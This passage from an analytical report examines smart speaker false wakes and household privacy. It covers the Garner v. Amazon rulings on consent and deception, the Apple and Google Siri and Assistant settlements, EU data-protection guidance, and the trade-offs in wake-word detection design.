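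It is less clear whether deletion has always worked. The Justice Department alleged that Amazon repeatedly failed to delete location data collected by the Alexa app. It said Amazon found the problem in February 2018, wrongly recorded it as fixed that October, took corrective action in September 2019 and then discovered further errors until early 2022. Voice recordings are different data, but an owner who deletes one relies on the same company to remove every copy.

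The *Garner* plaintiffs make similar allegations about audio, and the ruling in that case is easy to misread. Amazon asked for judgment without a trial, so the US District Court for the Western District of Washington had to decide whether the consumer protection claim could succeed if the plaintiffs were right about the disputed facts. Judge Lasnik rejected some accusations and, for the sake of argument, assumed others were true.

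| What the plaintiffs alleged | What the judge did |
|---|---|
| Amazon concealed that it kept Alexa data indefinitely | Rejected it, because Amazon had disclosed this clearly and repeatedly |
| Amazon concealed that it used the data to improve services other than Alexa | Rejected it, because Amazon's disclosures covered all its services |
| Amazon misled people about keeping, reviewing and using false-wake recordings | Assumed it for part of the period, while noting that the FAQs had covered the subject since at least 2019 |
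| Amazon failed to delete audio when customers asked | Assumed it |
| Amazon kept transcripts after customers asked it to delete the audio | Assumed that this made its promise misleading |
| Amazon misled people about security, since hundreds of employees had access | Rejected it, because the plaintiffs pointed to no such statement |

The plaintiffs lost this claim anyway because they could not show that the assumed deception had harmed them. None of them said they had tried to delete a recording. Amazon produced undisputed evidence that nobody had reviewed the false-wake recordings in their accounts. The plaintiffs also had not shown that they read the disclosures they called misleading, so the disclosures could not have caused them to buy or use an Echo.

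The ruling is therefore good evidence that Amazon told customers it kept their recordings, but it doesn't show whether Amazon's deletion worked. Telling customers also doesn't ensure that they know, and in the survey by Malkin and colleagues, fewer than half of owners knew their recordings were kept.

Riley (2026) reports in *Amazon Alexa Users Seek To Revive Class Deception Claims* that the plaintiffs asked Lasnik in April 2026 to reinstate the claim, arguing that he had overlooked competing evidence. Amazon opposed the request on 15 May, according to Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al* (2021), a running record of the case. Separate wiretapping claims over false wakes survive and depend on consent.

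### The end of local processing on the Echo

Some American Echo owners could once avoid relying on Amazon to delete their recordings. A setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" made the device convert speech to text itself and keep the audio at home. Amazon withdrew the setting on 28 March 2025.

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that the setting worked only on the fourth-generation Echo Dot, the Echo Show 10 and the Echo Show 15, and only in US English. Amazon's help text, which a blogger preserved in *Alexa Removing “Do Not Send Voice Recordings” Feature*, instead lists the devices that could process speech as the two Shows and the fourth-generation Echo, a larger speaker than the Dot. Several smaller or older models, including third- to fifth-generation Dots, could use the setting if one of those three was on the same home network. The help text is the better authority, and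 it means the setting was available in more homes than the news reports implied.

Amazon said that fewer than 0.03 percent of its customers used the setting, but that is a poor guide to how many people wanted it. The figure includes customers whose devices could not use the setting, and many of the rest had probably never heard of it. The blogger wrote about technology and owned a compatible Echo Dot, but had not heard of it either.

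Even with the setting on, Amazon received the text of every command, as the technology journalist Jennifer Pattison Tuohy explained on a TWiT podcast. It also received audio if the owner made a call, sent a message or announcement, trained Alexa to recognise a voice, or used Alexa Guard, a home security feature. Some functions, such as live translation, stopped working. After a false wake at the dinner table, the woman's voice would have stayed in the house, but Amazon would presumably have received any of her words that the device transcribed.

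Amazon moved the remaining users to "Don't save recordings", so their audio now goes to its servers and is deleted after processing. According to BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon* (2025), the switch also deleted their saved recordings and disabled voice ID. An article in The Conversation (2025) treated this as the loss of a second privacy feature, since people who refuse storage must now give up personalisation.

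Amazon said its new generative AI features need the cloud's processing power. This is plausible for Alexa+, whose language models are too large for a speaker, but less convincing for someone who only wants to switch on the lights, which an Echo can do offline. Jackson concluded that Amazon wanted more voice data for training AI. Amazon does not keep the audio of the customers it moved, so the change gives it little extra voice data unless they later allow storage, which they must do to get voice ID back.

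The main loss is certainty. Someone monitoring a home network can tell whether a speaker has uploaded audio, as Dubois and colleagues did, but nobody outside Amazon can tell whether the company deleted the audio afterwards. The few households with the old setting could test whether it protected them, but its replacement depends on Amazon keeping its word.

### Advertising

Amazon openly uses deliberate requests for advertising. In its FAQs, it says that someone who asks Alexa to order paper towels may see or hear advertisements for cleaning products. Owners can turn off interest-based advertising on Alexa, but the setting does not cover Amazon's other services, such as Fire TV. Outside developers and radio providers receive an advertising identifier for each customer. If a customer refuses targeted advertisements, these companies still receive the identifier for purposes such as preventing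 fraud.

In a 2023 study, Umar Iqbal and colleagues used Echo speakers to build profiles of fictional people with different interests, then compared the advertisements and advertisers' bids that each profile attracted. They found that Amazon inferred interests from how people used the speaker, and that some advertisers bid up to 30 times as much to reach profiles with a history of use as to reach those without one. The experiment used deliberate requests to Alexa, so it does not show what happens to conversations recorded by accident.

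In 2023, the same federal court in Washington state dismissed a claim in *Gray v. Amazon* over the use of voice data for advertising, because Amazon's policies allowed it. An appeals court upheld the decision in 2024.

Amazon does not rule out using accidental recordings to target advertisements. It says that it targets them by a customer's "interactions", and its systems may count an accidental recording as an interaction if the transcript looks like a request. But there is no evidence that this happens to any noticeable extent, and it is unlikely to explain the eerie advertisements that people report. Two or three sentence fragments a month, few of which mention a product, would add almost nothing to what Amazon knows from a customer's searches and purchases.

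Apple said in January 2025 that it had never used Siri data to build marketing profiles. Google promised in 2019 not to use audio recordings from its home devices for advertising, but reserved the right to use the text of what people asked the Assistant. If a false wake produced a transcript, only Apple's statement would clearly cover it.

### Police requests

Courts can force a company to hand over recordings that it would never share voluntarily. In 2015, police in Bentonville, Arkansas, found a man dead in a hot tub and charged the owner of the house with murder. They got a warrant for audio from the owner's Echo, hoping it had recorded something that night. Amazon resisted, arguing that the constitutional right to free speech protected people's requests to Alexa, and gave up the recordings in 2017 only after the defendant agreed. Prosecutors later dropped the charge. In 2018, a judge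 in New Hampshire ordered Amazon to produce any recordings from an Echo in a house where two women had been killed.

In both cases, investigators were hoping that the Echo had recorded by mistake, since people are unlikely to speak to Alexa during a killing. At 2.4 false wakes a month, the chance that an Echo woke by mistake in any particular hour is about one in 300, though it would be higher in an hour of shouting. Deliberate commands have been more useful. In Wales in 2023, a court sentencing a man for murdering his wife heard that Alexa had stored the commands he gave around the time of the killing, in which he sounded out of breath.

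Police can get only what the company still has. An Echo owner who has never changed the settings may have years of audio and text on Amazon's servers, while one who saves no recordings has 30 days of transcripts. Apple's transcripts would be harder to trace to a suspect, because Apple stores them under a random identifier. Police cannot get sound that passed through the buffer without waking the speaker, because it no longer exists. A household has no say once a court has issued an order, and can only reduce what the company has stored before then.

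## Whether people in the home have consented

A company that holds a recording of a household's conversation can usually point to when the household agreed to it. An Echo does not work until someone registers it, which requires accepting the terms of use. A welcome screen explains that Amazon processes and keeps Alexa audio in the cloud. Amazon says the terms also bind "all other persons who use Alexa under your account". In its view, owners who register have accepted, for themselves and everyone they live with, that the speaker will sometimes record by mistake.

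Critics answer that hardly anybody reads the terms, and that a partner, a child or a dinner guest never saw the welcome screen. American judges have been much more receptive to the complaint about partners than to the one about unread terms. In *Garner v. Amazon*, for example, registrants and non-registrants sued together, and the judge treated them differently.

### Terms that nobody read

Kaeli Garner sued Amazon in June 2021. In May 2022, Judge Lasnik dismissed the registered users' wiretap claims because they had consented in advance to Amazon intercepting their speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Alexa Privacy Suit's Registered User Wiretap Claims Axed* (2022). The registered users kept a claim under Washington State's Consumer Protection Act. Lasnik let them pursue it as a class in July 2025, then dismissed it on 31 March 2026.

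To win under that law, a customer has to prove that a company did something unfair or deceptive in the course of trade, that this affected the public interest, and that the customer lost business or property as a result. Conduct can be deceptive even if the company did not mean to deceive anyone, as long as it could mislead a substantial part of the public. The court judges this by the overall impression on a reasonable customer.

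In the order from the US District Court for the Western District of Washington, Judge Lasnik found that Amazon had disclosed false wakes during registration and had explained how and why they happen. Amazon had not told customers how often they happen, but it had not given a misleading figure either. The plaintiffs also complained that the Echo sends a split second of sound recorded before the wake word. Amazon's FAQs had warned since 2014 that recordings could include "a few seconds of audio before the wake word", which is longer than the Echo sends.

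The plaintiffs objected that nobody has to agree to a list of FAQs. Lasnik replied that agreement was irrelevant to a deception claim, which depends on whether the information available to customers, taken as a whole, would mislead them. He thought the FAQs were easy to find and plainly written, and that customers could not ignore part of what Amazon had published and then accuse it of leaving that part out.

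The judge was willing to assume that Amazon had misled people about false-wake recordings before 2019, and that taking their voice data without payment could count as a loss of property. The claim still failed because the plaintiffs had not shown that they read the statements in question.

The terms bind an owner who never read them, but the same owner cannot sue over misleading statances he or she never read. Both rules are established law, and both favor the company when the owner doesn't read. Courts generally hold people to contracts they accept unread, and a false statement that never reached a customer cannot have influenced the purchase.

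Lasnik was right that a curious owner could have learned from Amazon how false wakes work. But no owner could have learned how many to expect, because the estimate of one to three a month came out only through the lawsuit. An owner can agree to an occasional mistake without knowing whether "occasional" means yearly or daily. The disclosure is a fair answer to the charge that Amazon hid the problem, but much weaker evidence that owners weighed the problem and accepted it.

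### A partner who set up the speaker

The non-registrants accused Amazon of wiretapping, which in most American states means secretly intercepting or recording a private conversation. Six people had individual claims as non-registrants before the court in March 2026. Two of them, Garner and Ronald Johnson, had hoped to represent people who never registered a device, Garner in California and Johnson in Pennsylvania. But both had registered one, so they had accepted the same terms as the other registrants.

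That left Lorlie Tesoriero in Washington, Ricky Babani in Florida, Michael McNealy in New Hampshire and Caron Watkins in Maryland. Amazon wanted Washington law to govern all four. Lasnik decided to apply the law of each person's home state, since the recording happened there and they had no contract with Amazon specifying another state's law.

Amazon then argued that McNealy and Tesoriero had in effect registered, because their spouses had acted as their agents. An agent can bind another person if that person's words or conduct give the agent good reason to think the person wants the agent to act for them. McNealy and his wife had bought their first Alexa device together. He had given her permission to use his name and to do anything for him with electronic equipment, and she had programmed functions that he asked for. Lasnik held that her acceptance of the terms was also his, and dismissed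 his claim.

Tesoriero's husband had bought and set up their device, and nothing suggested that she was involved. Amazon relied on her remark that she was not technically minded and left such things to him. She had said this when describing who opened the box. Lasnik thought a reasonable person could read it as not giving her husband permission to sign contracts for her, and her claim survived.

Lasnik dismissed Garner's and Johnson's wiretap claims because they had registered devices themselves, but he dismissed McNealy's because of what his wife did. Courthouse News' *Amazon wins partial dismissal in Alexa wiretapping class action* blurred this difference by reporting that all three had registered devices themselves. McNealy's result matters more for couples, because a person who shops for the speaker with a partner and asks for a feature or two may have accepted the terms without ever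 seeing them.

Amazon's clause about "all other persons" did not help it against the non-registrants. People who knowingly take the benefits of a contract usually have to accept its burdens, but the non-registrants were suing under wiretap laws and claimed nothing under Amazon's terms. Lasnik held that "simply using a tool, toy, device, or appliance" someone else bought does not show awareness of the buyer's contract. People can speak to an Echo without signing in, and Lasnik contrasted the case with an earlier one in which a husband had shopped through his wife's Amazon account and so presented himself as the account holder.

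Lasnik also cited *B.F. v. Amazon*, a 2021 appeal in which the judges declined to hold children to an arbitration clause that their parents had accepted. Courts elsewhere may be more favorable to Amazon on the question of spouses. A federal court in California has read that state's law as automatically making one spouse the other's agent, but Lasnik found no such presumption in Washington.

### Commands, conversations and the limits of a class

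Even for people who had not registered a device, only recordings from false wakes remained in dispute. Alexa cannot carry out a command such as "Alexa, set a timer" without recording it, so Judge Lasnik treated giving such a command as consent. Federal law also allows these recordings, because a party to a conversation may record it and Amazon is a party to requests made to Alexa.

Amazon cited *State v. Townsend*, a 2002 Washington Supreme Court decision, to argue that people also consent to recordings made by false wakes. Townsend had objected to the recording of his emails and chat messages. The court held that a person who knows a medium will record his messages, and uses it anyway, has consented. Judge Lasnik rejected the comparison with a family talking at home, since their conversation "had no technological component at all". Townsend had also received a warning about recording from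 the software he used, whereas Tesoriero never had to look at Amazon's policies. Their existence "somewhere on the internet" did not prove that she knew of them.

Amazon argued that an Echo is not designed to record conversations meant for other people. Lasnik answered that it is designed to record speech, whether or not a particular recording is a mistake. Amazon also argued that false wakes capture fragments too short or garbled to count as private conversations. Lasnik saw some merit in this, because Washington law excludes recordings that consist mainly of unintelligible sound, even if they contain a few words. But not every false wake would fit that description, so a court would have to examine Tesoriero's recordings one at a time.

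This could exclude many of them. A typical false wake lasts four seconds or less and might capture only a meaningless half-sentence, but a ten-second recording of a woman describing her mother's diagnosis would almost certainly qualify.

The need to examine each recording also prevents non-registrants from suing as a group. Lasnik had refused to certify their class in July 2025 because they offered no way to work out how many unauthorised recordings Amazon had made of each person, according to MLex's *Alexa users get one class certified in US privacy suit against Amazon* (2025). This is difficult to work out because Amazon files recordings under the registrant's account, and a visitor or partner has no separate file. The people with the best legal objection to false wakes therefore have to sue Amazon individually over a few seconds of speech.

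### When knowing counts as agreeing

Tesoriero's claim under Washington law covers only recordings made before the lawsuit. Lasnik found that Amazon could not show that she understood the risk before then. She knew that Alexa responded to its wake word, had created a voice profile to help it recognize her accent, and had chosen how it should address her, but this did not prove that she knew it might record her conversations with other people.

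Her complaint described false wakes, which showed that she knew about them, yet she kept the device and continued to use it. Under *Townsend*, a person who knows about the recording and carries on has consented, so Lasnik held that she had impliedly consented to every false wake after the case began.

The order's reading of *Townsend* seems sound, but the rule suits chat software better than a speaker in a shared home. Townsend could have stopped typing to avoid being recorded. Tesoriero could perhaps have muted or unplugged the speaker, but her husband had bought it, and she could not avoid the risk entirely unless he agreed to stop using it or she stayed out of the room. The order does not discuss whether she tried any of this.

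The rule also has the strange effect of disadvantaging people who know more than Tesoriero did. A person in Washington who lives with an Echo and has followed *Garner* closely has probably lost the claim she still has. Companies could protect themselves by telling everyone in a household about false wakes, and then at least everyone would know. At present the law protects companies only against claims from people they have actually informed, and a notice seen by one person at registration does not inform the others.

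### Can an accident be intentional?

The federal wiretap act forbids only intentional interception. Amazon argued that a false wake is by definition unintended, that people who live with an Alexa device cannot reasonably expect it never to record them, and that using a recording later is not an offence if it was made lawfully. Judge Lasnik left the first two questions for trial. He wrote that Amazon had sold recording devices for people's homes knowing that about one in 100 recordings was a false wake.

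Amazon's engineers don't want an Echo to mistake "Alexis" for "Alexa", but false wakes are a predictable result of the threshold Amazon chose for detecting the wake word. A jury could conclude that a company which sets the threshold and keeps the resulting recordings has accepted them as part of the product. Still, knowing that something will happen is different from intending it, just as a carmaker that knows some of its brakes will fail doesn't intend the crashes. Keeping and using the recordings after the mistake seems a stronger ground for blame than the mistake itself.

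The order does not address another weakness in the federal claims. Federal law permits an interception if one party to the conversation agreed to it beforehand, and Lasnik had already ruled that registrants had agreed. If Tesoriero was talking to her husband, his consent might be enough. Washington, Florida and Maryland generally require everyone in a private conversation to agree, so the state claims may hold up better.

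Babani's and Watkins's state claims survived because Amazon had not analysed the Florida or Maryland statute and had simply asserted that both worked like Washington's. Lasnik held that this was not enough to win without a trial. He did not decide that a false wake breaks the law in any of the three states.

Only three people's individual claims about false wakes remain in *Garner*. Law360's running record of the case lists no ruling on the registrants' request to restore their class claim, so the March dismissal seems to stand.

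### The Apple and Google settlements

Apple and Google both paid to settle similar cases before a jury could consider consent. The lawsuits began within weeks of the contractors' leaks in the summer of 2019. Asif Kumandan, Melissa Spurr and Spurr's child sued Google on 25 July, according to the *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* (2026). The first complaint against Apple followed on 7 August and also had a child as a plaintiff, according to the *Lopez v Apple Settlement Agreement* (2024).

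In both cases, the plaintiffs alleged that the assistant had recorded people who had not called it and that the company had let outside reviewers hear the recordings. *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs suing Google also alleged that its devices could start recording to collect training data, or in response to "alarm events" such as breaking glass.

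News reports gave more prominence to advertising. Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026) describes the Google plaintiffs as smartphone users who objected to targeted advertisements, and Associated Press' *Apple agrees to pay $95 million to settle lawsuit alleging Siri eavesdrops* (2025) recounts a similar allegation against Apple. No court found either allegation true. The case summary that Google's customers received does not mention advertising and covers speakers and smart displays as well as phones.

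*Lopez v. Apple, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) limits the class eligible for money to people who owned or bought a Siri device. The Google settlement also covers members of a user's household, according to the same court's *Notice of Proposed Class Action Settlement*.

| | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | 17 September 2014 to 31 December 2024 | 18 May 2016 to 19 March 2026 |
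| Who could claim | Owners and buyers whose private speech Apple obtained through an unintended activation | Buyers of Google's own devices, plus users and household members whom a false wake recorded or whose speech went to outside reviewers |
| Fund | $95 million | $68 million |
| Claims | 2.2 to 2.4 million | About 1.49 million |
| Payment | $8.02 per device, for up to five | About $18 to $56 for buyers, for up to three devices, and $2 to $10 for people recorded |
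| Final approval | September 2025 | 13 October 2026 |
| Admission of wrongdoing | None | None |

Apple's Siri settlement paid $8.02 per device, well under the $20 cap, probably because people claimed for several devices each. iDrop News' *Apple's $95M Siri Settlement Payouts Are Arriving* instead attributes the low payment to more applicants than expected. But OpenClassActions' *Apple Paid $95 Million Over Siri Secretly Recording You* (2026) counts about 2.19 million claims from an estimated 85.2 million eligible people, or 2.6 percent, below the 3 to 5 percent the lawyers had expected. After roughly $35 million in fees and costs, the fund had about $60 million left, enough to pay for some 7.5 million devices, or more than three per claimant on average.

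Google's formula gives buyers four points for each device and gives anyone Google recorded one point, however many recordings there were. The expected payments to buyers work out to about $4.60 a point. Someone who bought a Google Home and never had a false wake can therefore collect about four times as much as a partner whose conversation a contractor heard.

The settlement paid household members less than buyers, which matches the strength of their legal claims but seems the reverse of the harm to their privacy. In December 2022 the court had let buyers proceed as a class for breach of contract and unfair competition, but had refused to certify classes for people with false-wake recordings or recordings that reviewers heard. Household members therefore received money in the settlement that they had failed to win in court. Guests who neither had a Google Assistant device nor lived with someone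 who did got nothing.

The settlement amounts do not show who was right. Apple paid around 6 percent of the roughly $1.5 billion that the plaintiffs' lawyers estimated it might have owed after losing at trial, and each company continued to deny the allegations. *$95M Apple Siri Settlement, Approved by Court, Resolves Class Action Lawsuit* reports that Apple agreed to delete individual Siri recordings from before October 2019 and to publish a page explaining how people opt in to sharing audio. Deletion offers some benefit to the millions who never filed a claim, and to people in their homes who could not file one.

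### Settling the dates

Several published dates for these cases are wrong or hard to reconcile. MacDailyNews' *Apple is distributing $95 million Siri settlement payouts under 'Lopez Voice Assistant'* (2026) dates the Apple suit to 2021, two years late. It also dates the first payments to "Saturday, January 25, 2026", but that day was a Sunday, and TechRepublic's *$95M Payout* reports that payments started to appear on Friday, 23 January.

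Judge Jeffrey White gave the Apple settlement final approval on 4 September 2025, and Bloomberg Law's *Apple's $95 Million Deal Over Siri Recordings Gets Final Nod* (2025) reported his order that day. He signed an amended order on 22 September. Lowey, one of the law firms that won the settlement, gives the date as 16 October in *The Courts Granted Final Approval for Apple Siri Litigation for $95 Million*, but that may refer to a later step in the case. September is right, because the court's own order is the better authority.

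Judge Beth Labson Freeman gave the Google settlement preliminary approval on 19 March 2026, held the final hearing on 1 October and gave final approval on 13 October, overruling seven objections. She awarded the lawyers about $22.7 million and cut each named plaintiff's award from the requested $10,000 to $5,000. Claimants were due to be paid only after she entered a final judgment and the courts resolved any appeals.

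### Silence as agreement

The settlements themselves relied on a thin form of consent. Anyone in the Google classes who did nothing got no payment and gave up the right to sue over the same events. That includes household members, who may well not have known about the case, since Google would not necessarily have had their email addresses.

Leaving the Apple case took more effort. Two law firms submitted opt-out requests on behalf of lists of people. White rejected the requests because they did not reliably show that those people wanted to leave, and he found that the firms had given people incomplete and misleading information. He ordered a corrective notice so that each person could decide individually. It is reasonable to require reliable evidence of what each person wants, and no speaker company applies so strict a standard to the people in the room.

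American class actions can include people who never signed up, because nobody could collect millions of signatures over claims worth a few dollars. Smart speaker makers could offer much the same excuse for registering only one person per household.

### The European position

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a company needs more than a warning to obtain consent. Consent must be a freely given, specific and informed choice that a person makes by a clear affirmative act, so silence or inactivity does not count. A husband's click could not count as his wife's consent, and she could not consent just by staying in her own kitchen after learning about false wakes, although Tesoriero did consent that way under Washington law.

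Consent is only one of the legal grounds on which a European company can process personal data, so processing without it is not necessarily illegal. In its 2021 guidelines on virtual voice assistants, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, distinguishes registered users, non-registered users who speak to the assistant on purpose, and accidental users whom the device picks up by mistake. The board expects companies to inform all three.

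A second law, the ePrivacy Directive, requires a company to get consent before storing information on somebody's device or reading information from it, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user has requested. The board accepts that carrying out a command falls within the exception, but a company needs consent to use the same audio to improve the assistant or build an advertising profile.

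A false wake fits the exception badly because nobody requested anything. The board says that a company that discovers it has processed speech by accident must check whether it has a valid legal basis for each use of the data, and must delete the data if it has none. Amazon puts false wakes in the owner's history, which leaves much of the work of finding and deleting them to the household. The board also encourages designers to filter out background voices and to signal clearly when a device is listening for its wake word and when it has started recording.

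The guidelines interpret the law and do not bind courts, and it is unclear how a speaker without a screen could inform a guest. Enforcement has been modest. Hamburg's 2019 proceedings against Google ended with the company promising to pause transcription. In October 2025, Paris prosecutors opened an investigation into Siri recordings after a complaint from the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, which relied on a former contractor's account. The investigation does not establish wrongdoing, and it concerns the reviewing of recordings more than the consent of other people in the home. European households have stronger rights on paper, but there is little case law so far to show how well those rights protect people after a false wake.

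### What guests and housemates know and want

People who share a home seldom divide themselves into registrants and non-registrants, as lawyers do when they ask whether a non-registrant agreed. Meng and colleagues interviewed mostly students and young professionals, and found that those who regularly used a housemate's speaker thought of it as partly theirs, though they lacked the account holder's controls. Tesoriero was in a similar position, as she had a voice profile and a preferred form of address on a device her husband had registered.

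The visitors had much the same worries as the residents, including constant monitoring and how little information there is about what the speaker is doing. Meng and colleagues also found an unwritten etiquette for using other people's speakers, based on trust between host and guest. This etiquette can stop a visitor from ordering something on the host's account, but it doesn't prevent false wakes, which can happen even when everyone is polite.

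Judging by Scheuneman's thesis, visitors seem no better informed than owners. Hosts can't be relied on to explain the speaker, because many misunderstand it themselves and few think about guests unprompted. Even Google's head of devices, Rick Osterloh, seemed not to have considered whether owners should tell visitors when the BBC asked him in October 2019. He answered that they should, said that he did so himself, and suggested that the products should give some indication too.

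*I would have to evaluate their objections* (2021), a larger study by Camille Cobb and colleagues, looked at what happens when guests do object. The researchers held five focus groups and then surveyed 386 American adults, chosen to match the population, about other people's smart home devices. People without such devices were often uncomfortable with the idea of having them at home, but less concerned about encountering them in houses where they worked. Respondents were interested in technical fixes, but many also imagined the guest and the owner talking openly and agreeing on what to do.

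A conversation about muting the speaker is probably the most practical form of consent in a living room, and the owner only has to press a button. It works best between friends. A cleaner, carer or lodger has more to lose by asking, and a child may not know there is anything to ask about. None of them can ask about a speaker they haven't noticed.

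## What a better-designed trigger can and cannot fix

If a smart speaker never woke by mistake, guests would have little reason to ask their hosts to mute it. Several researchers who have measured false wakes, or interviewed people who worry about them, accept that the speaker must wait for a signal and propose better ones, ranging from a longer wake phrase to a camera that checks whether anyone is looking at the device. A new trigger is worth having only if it keeps more household speech from leaving the home than the current one does and people are willing to use it every day.

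### Two errors and one threshold

The simplest reform is to raise the detector's threshold. This reduces false wakes but causes more missed wake words, as Apple acknowledges in its account of how Siri learns to recognise an owner's voice. The figures below are invented to illustrate the kind of choice a maker faces.

| Threshold (invented example) | False wakes per month | Missed wakes per 100 calls |
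|---|---|---|
| Low | 12 | 2 |
| Middle | 3 | 5 |
| High | 1 | 15 |

In a household that calls its speaker 240 times a month, about what Amazon's court figures imply, moving from the low setting to the middle one prevents nine false wakes a month but makes people repeat themselves about seven more times. Moving from the middle to the high setting prevents only two more false wakes and adds 24 more repeats. The first change looks worthwhile. Whether the second is depends on what the two recordings would have contained, which nobody can know in advance.

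Someone has to decide how many repeated calls are worth tolerating to prevent one unwanted recording, and measurement does not settle this. Apple explained in 2017 that it counts false wakes per hour but missed wakes as a share of attempts, so there is no setting at which the two error rates are equal.

The speaker's maker chooses the balance between missed and false wakes. Missed wakes annoy customers, and one who has to say "Alexa" three times may stop using the speaker. Most false wakes last a few seconds, many pass unnoticed, and the person recorded may be a visitor rather than a customer. A maker that loses customers over missed wakes therefore has a commercial reason to tolerate some false ones.

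Companies also have some reason to limit false wakes, which annoy owners and make the company pay to process speech it has no use for. False wakes are also easier for a company to count than missed ones. Apple estimated them every week from a sample of activations on customers' devices, but its system did not capture attempts that failed to wake Siri. To estimate those, it had to study near misses on devices its own staff carried, along with activations that had only just passed the threshold. Schönherr and colleagues found the Echo's threshold, but that number alone is not enough to work out how many missed or false wakes Amazon accepted.

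Makers can reduce the trade-off between missed wake words and false wakes, but they can't eliminate it. If a sound scores just below Apple's threshold, the detector becomes more sensitive for a few seconds, so repeating "Hey Siri" in the same voice wakes the device. Television dialogue that comes close twice in a row could also wake it, but Apple found that false wakes rose little because the sensitive period is so short.

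A better detector reduces both false activations and missed wake words. Apple compared two networks from early in Siri's development, and the larger one was more accurate. The iPhones of the time ran a small network continuously, with 32 units in each of its five layers, and started a second one with 192 units per layer only when the first detected a likely match. A plug-in speaker has no battery to drain, so it can run a larger model all the time, although detection already took half of the processor's time on the first Echo.

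Improvements are hard for outsiders to confirm, because good detectors make few mistakes. A detector that wakes falsely once a week would do so about six times in 1,000 hours of recordings, too few to distinguish it from a slightly better one. Apple therefore used thousands of hours of podcasts and other speech. The university studies played a few hundred hours, which was enough for the speakers of 2020 but may not be for today's.

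### Choosing the phrase

A better wake word can reduce accidental activations without making the speaker harder to wake. According to Schönherr and colleagues, Amazon chose "Alexa" because it sounded unusual, with soft vowels and an "x", and people seldom say it in ordinary talk. Amazon also offers "Computer", which the crew call the *Star Trek* computer that inspired Alexa, although people say that word often.

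A common wake word causes trouble even when the detector makes no mistake. In the same tests, the word "computer" woke the speaker set to respond to it 27 times during 24 hours of people reading aloud from *The Wall Street Journal*, mainly because of an article about IBM. Newscasts woke the speaker set to "Amazon" 62 times, 49 times with mentions of the company and 13 with mentions of the 2019 rainforest fires. These do not count as false wakes, but the difference would matter little to a family watching the news. A more accurate detector would not help, because it would still recognise the word.

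Longer wake words are less likely to be set off by similar-sounding words. Among single English words, the researchers found 255 similar-sounding triggers, including 75 for "Computer", 52 for "Alexa", 23 for "Echo" and 12 for "Amazon", but only seven for "Hey Siri" and three for Google's two phrases together. The test favors longer phrases, since a single word is unlikely to resemble two. But Siegert found a related pattern in human voices, where single-word imitations of Amazon's wake words activated the speaker more often than three-word ones.

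Making a wake word longer is not enough by itself to prevent accidental triggers. "Hey Cortana" had 38 similar-sounding triggers, more than "Echo", the shortest of the wake words. Schönherr and colleagues concluded that accidental triggering depends on how much a phrase differs from the common words of the language, and that adding a word is an easy way to increase that difference. They advised makers to use two words, since saying "Hey" takes the user almost no effort.

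Apple has since moved in the opposite direction. With its iOS 17 software, released in 2023, most of its devices began to respond to "Siri" as well as "Hey Siri". Apple calls the shorter phrase "phonetically challenging". The researchers' formula, which adds up weighted changes in sound and divides by the length of the wake word, shows how much harder the job becomes. Take "cereal", one of Apple's own examples of a confusing word. It contains all four sounds of "Siri" and adds two more:

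distance from "Siri" = (2 × 0.24) ÷ 4 = 0.12

Compared with "Hey Siri", which has six sounds, "cereal" also lacks the two sounds of "Hey":

distance from "Hey Siri" = (2 × 1.30 + 2 × 0.24) ÷ 6 = 0.51

Dropping "Hey" therefore brings "cereal" about four times closer to the wake word. The weights come from 2020 speakers, so the exact figures no longer apply to any product, but the direction of the change doesn't depend on them. An iPhone can compensate by checking whether the voice is its owner's, but a HomePod has to answer everyone in the room, so it relies more on its other checks.

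Apple presumably thought the convenience was worth the extra work, and its later checks may well catch the additional mistakes. The article gives no error rates for either phrase, so outsiders cannot tell whether HomePod owners get more false wakes than before.

Another proposal is to let each household invent its own wake word. A family with a daughter called Alexa can already switch to one of Amazon's other words, but all of them are in common use. Project Alias, a device that sits on top of a smart speaker, lets the owner choose any word or sound. It plays noise into the speaker's microphones until it detects that word or sound. A household could choose something its members wouldn't say by accident in any language they speak.

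A wake phrase that a household makes up is hard to test. Apple trained its detector on a large body of speech and made special recordings in kitchens, bedrooms, cars and restaurants, from close by and from across the room. A household has only a few examples of its own phrase and no way to find out how often a television will set it off. Project Alias also has to listen for the chosen phrase, so it adds a second always-on microphone to the room, though Amazon and Google do not control that one.

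### What a check on the server leaves exposed

Makers already catch many false wakes by checking the wake word again on their servers. Speakers therefore respond by mistake less often than they would with their own detectors alone, but the check protects privacy less than it seems to, because the audio has to leave the home to be checked.

Suppose the detector on the device wrongly passes ten sounds in every million, and the server rejects nine of them. The speaker responds to only one, so a user who judges by its responses would count one error in a million. But ten clips have left the home, and few people will notice the light coming on briefly for the other nine.

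Cloud verification shortens accidental recordings. If the server rejects nine of ten clips after a second and a half each and the other runs for ten seconds, the household uploads about 24 seconds of sound, compared with about 100 without the check. These clip lengths are in line with what Schönherr and colleagues saw on the Echo. A rejected clip contains little besides the sound that resembled the wake word, so it will rarely reveal anything, but the company still receives sound that nobody meant to send.

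The harm arises because the server's check lets a maker use a lower threshold. In the invented table, a speaker with the low setting misses only two calls in 100 but has 12 false wakes a month. If a server rejects nine in ten of those, the owner gets about one false response a month, as few as with the high setting, and still rarely has to repeat a request. The product seems better, but the household sends 12 clips a month instead of the one it would have sent with the high setting.

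In the German test in 2020, Microsoft's Cortana speaker woke by mistake more often than any other English-language speaker, but Microsoft's servers caught nearly all the errors. The speaker started to send sound about every hour and a half. A listener who noticed only the completed activations would have counted one in every 36 hours of audio.

The stage at which a company counts its errors therefore matters. If Amazon's figure of one mistake per million decisions covered only the mistakes that remained after the servers' check, it would leave out all the mistakes the servers had caught.

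### Checking again before anything leaves

If the speaker makes the second check itself and rejects the same nine sounds, it sends one clip out of the home and erases the other nine with the buffer. The household gains privacy, but the owner sees no change in how the speaker behaves, which may be why makers have had little commercial reason to hurry.

Apple has shown that the final check for the wake phrase can move from the server to the device. In 2017, if the speech recogniser on Apple's servers detected something like "Hey Seriously" rather than "Hey Siri", it sent a signal that put the phone back to sleep, but the server had already received the audio. Apple's newer devices make that check themselves.

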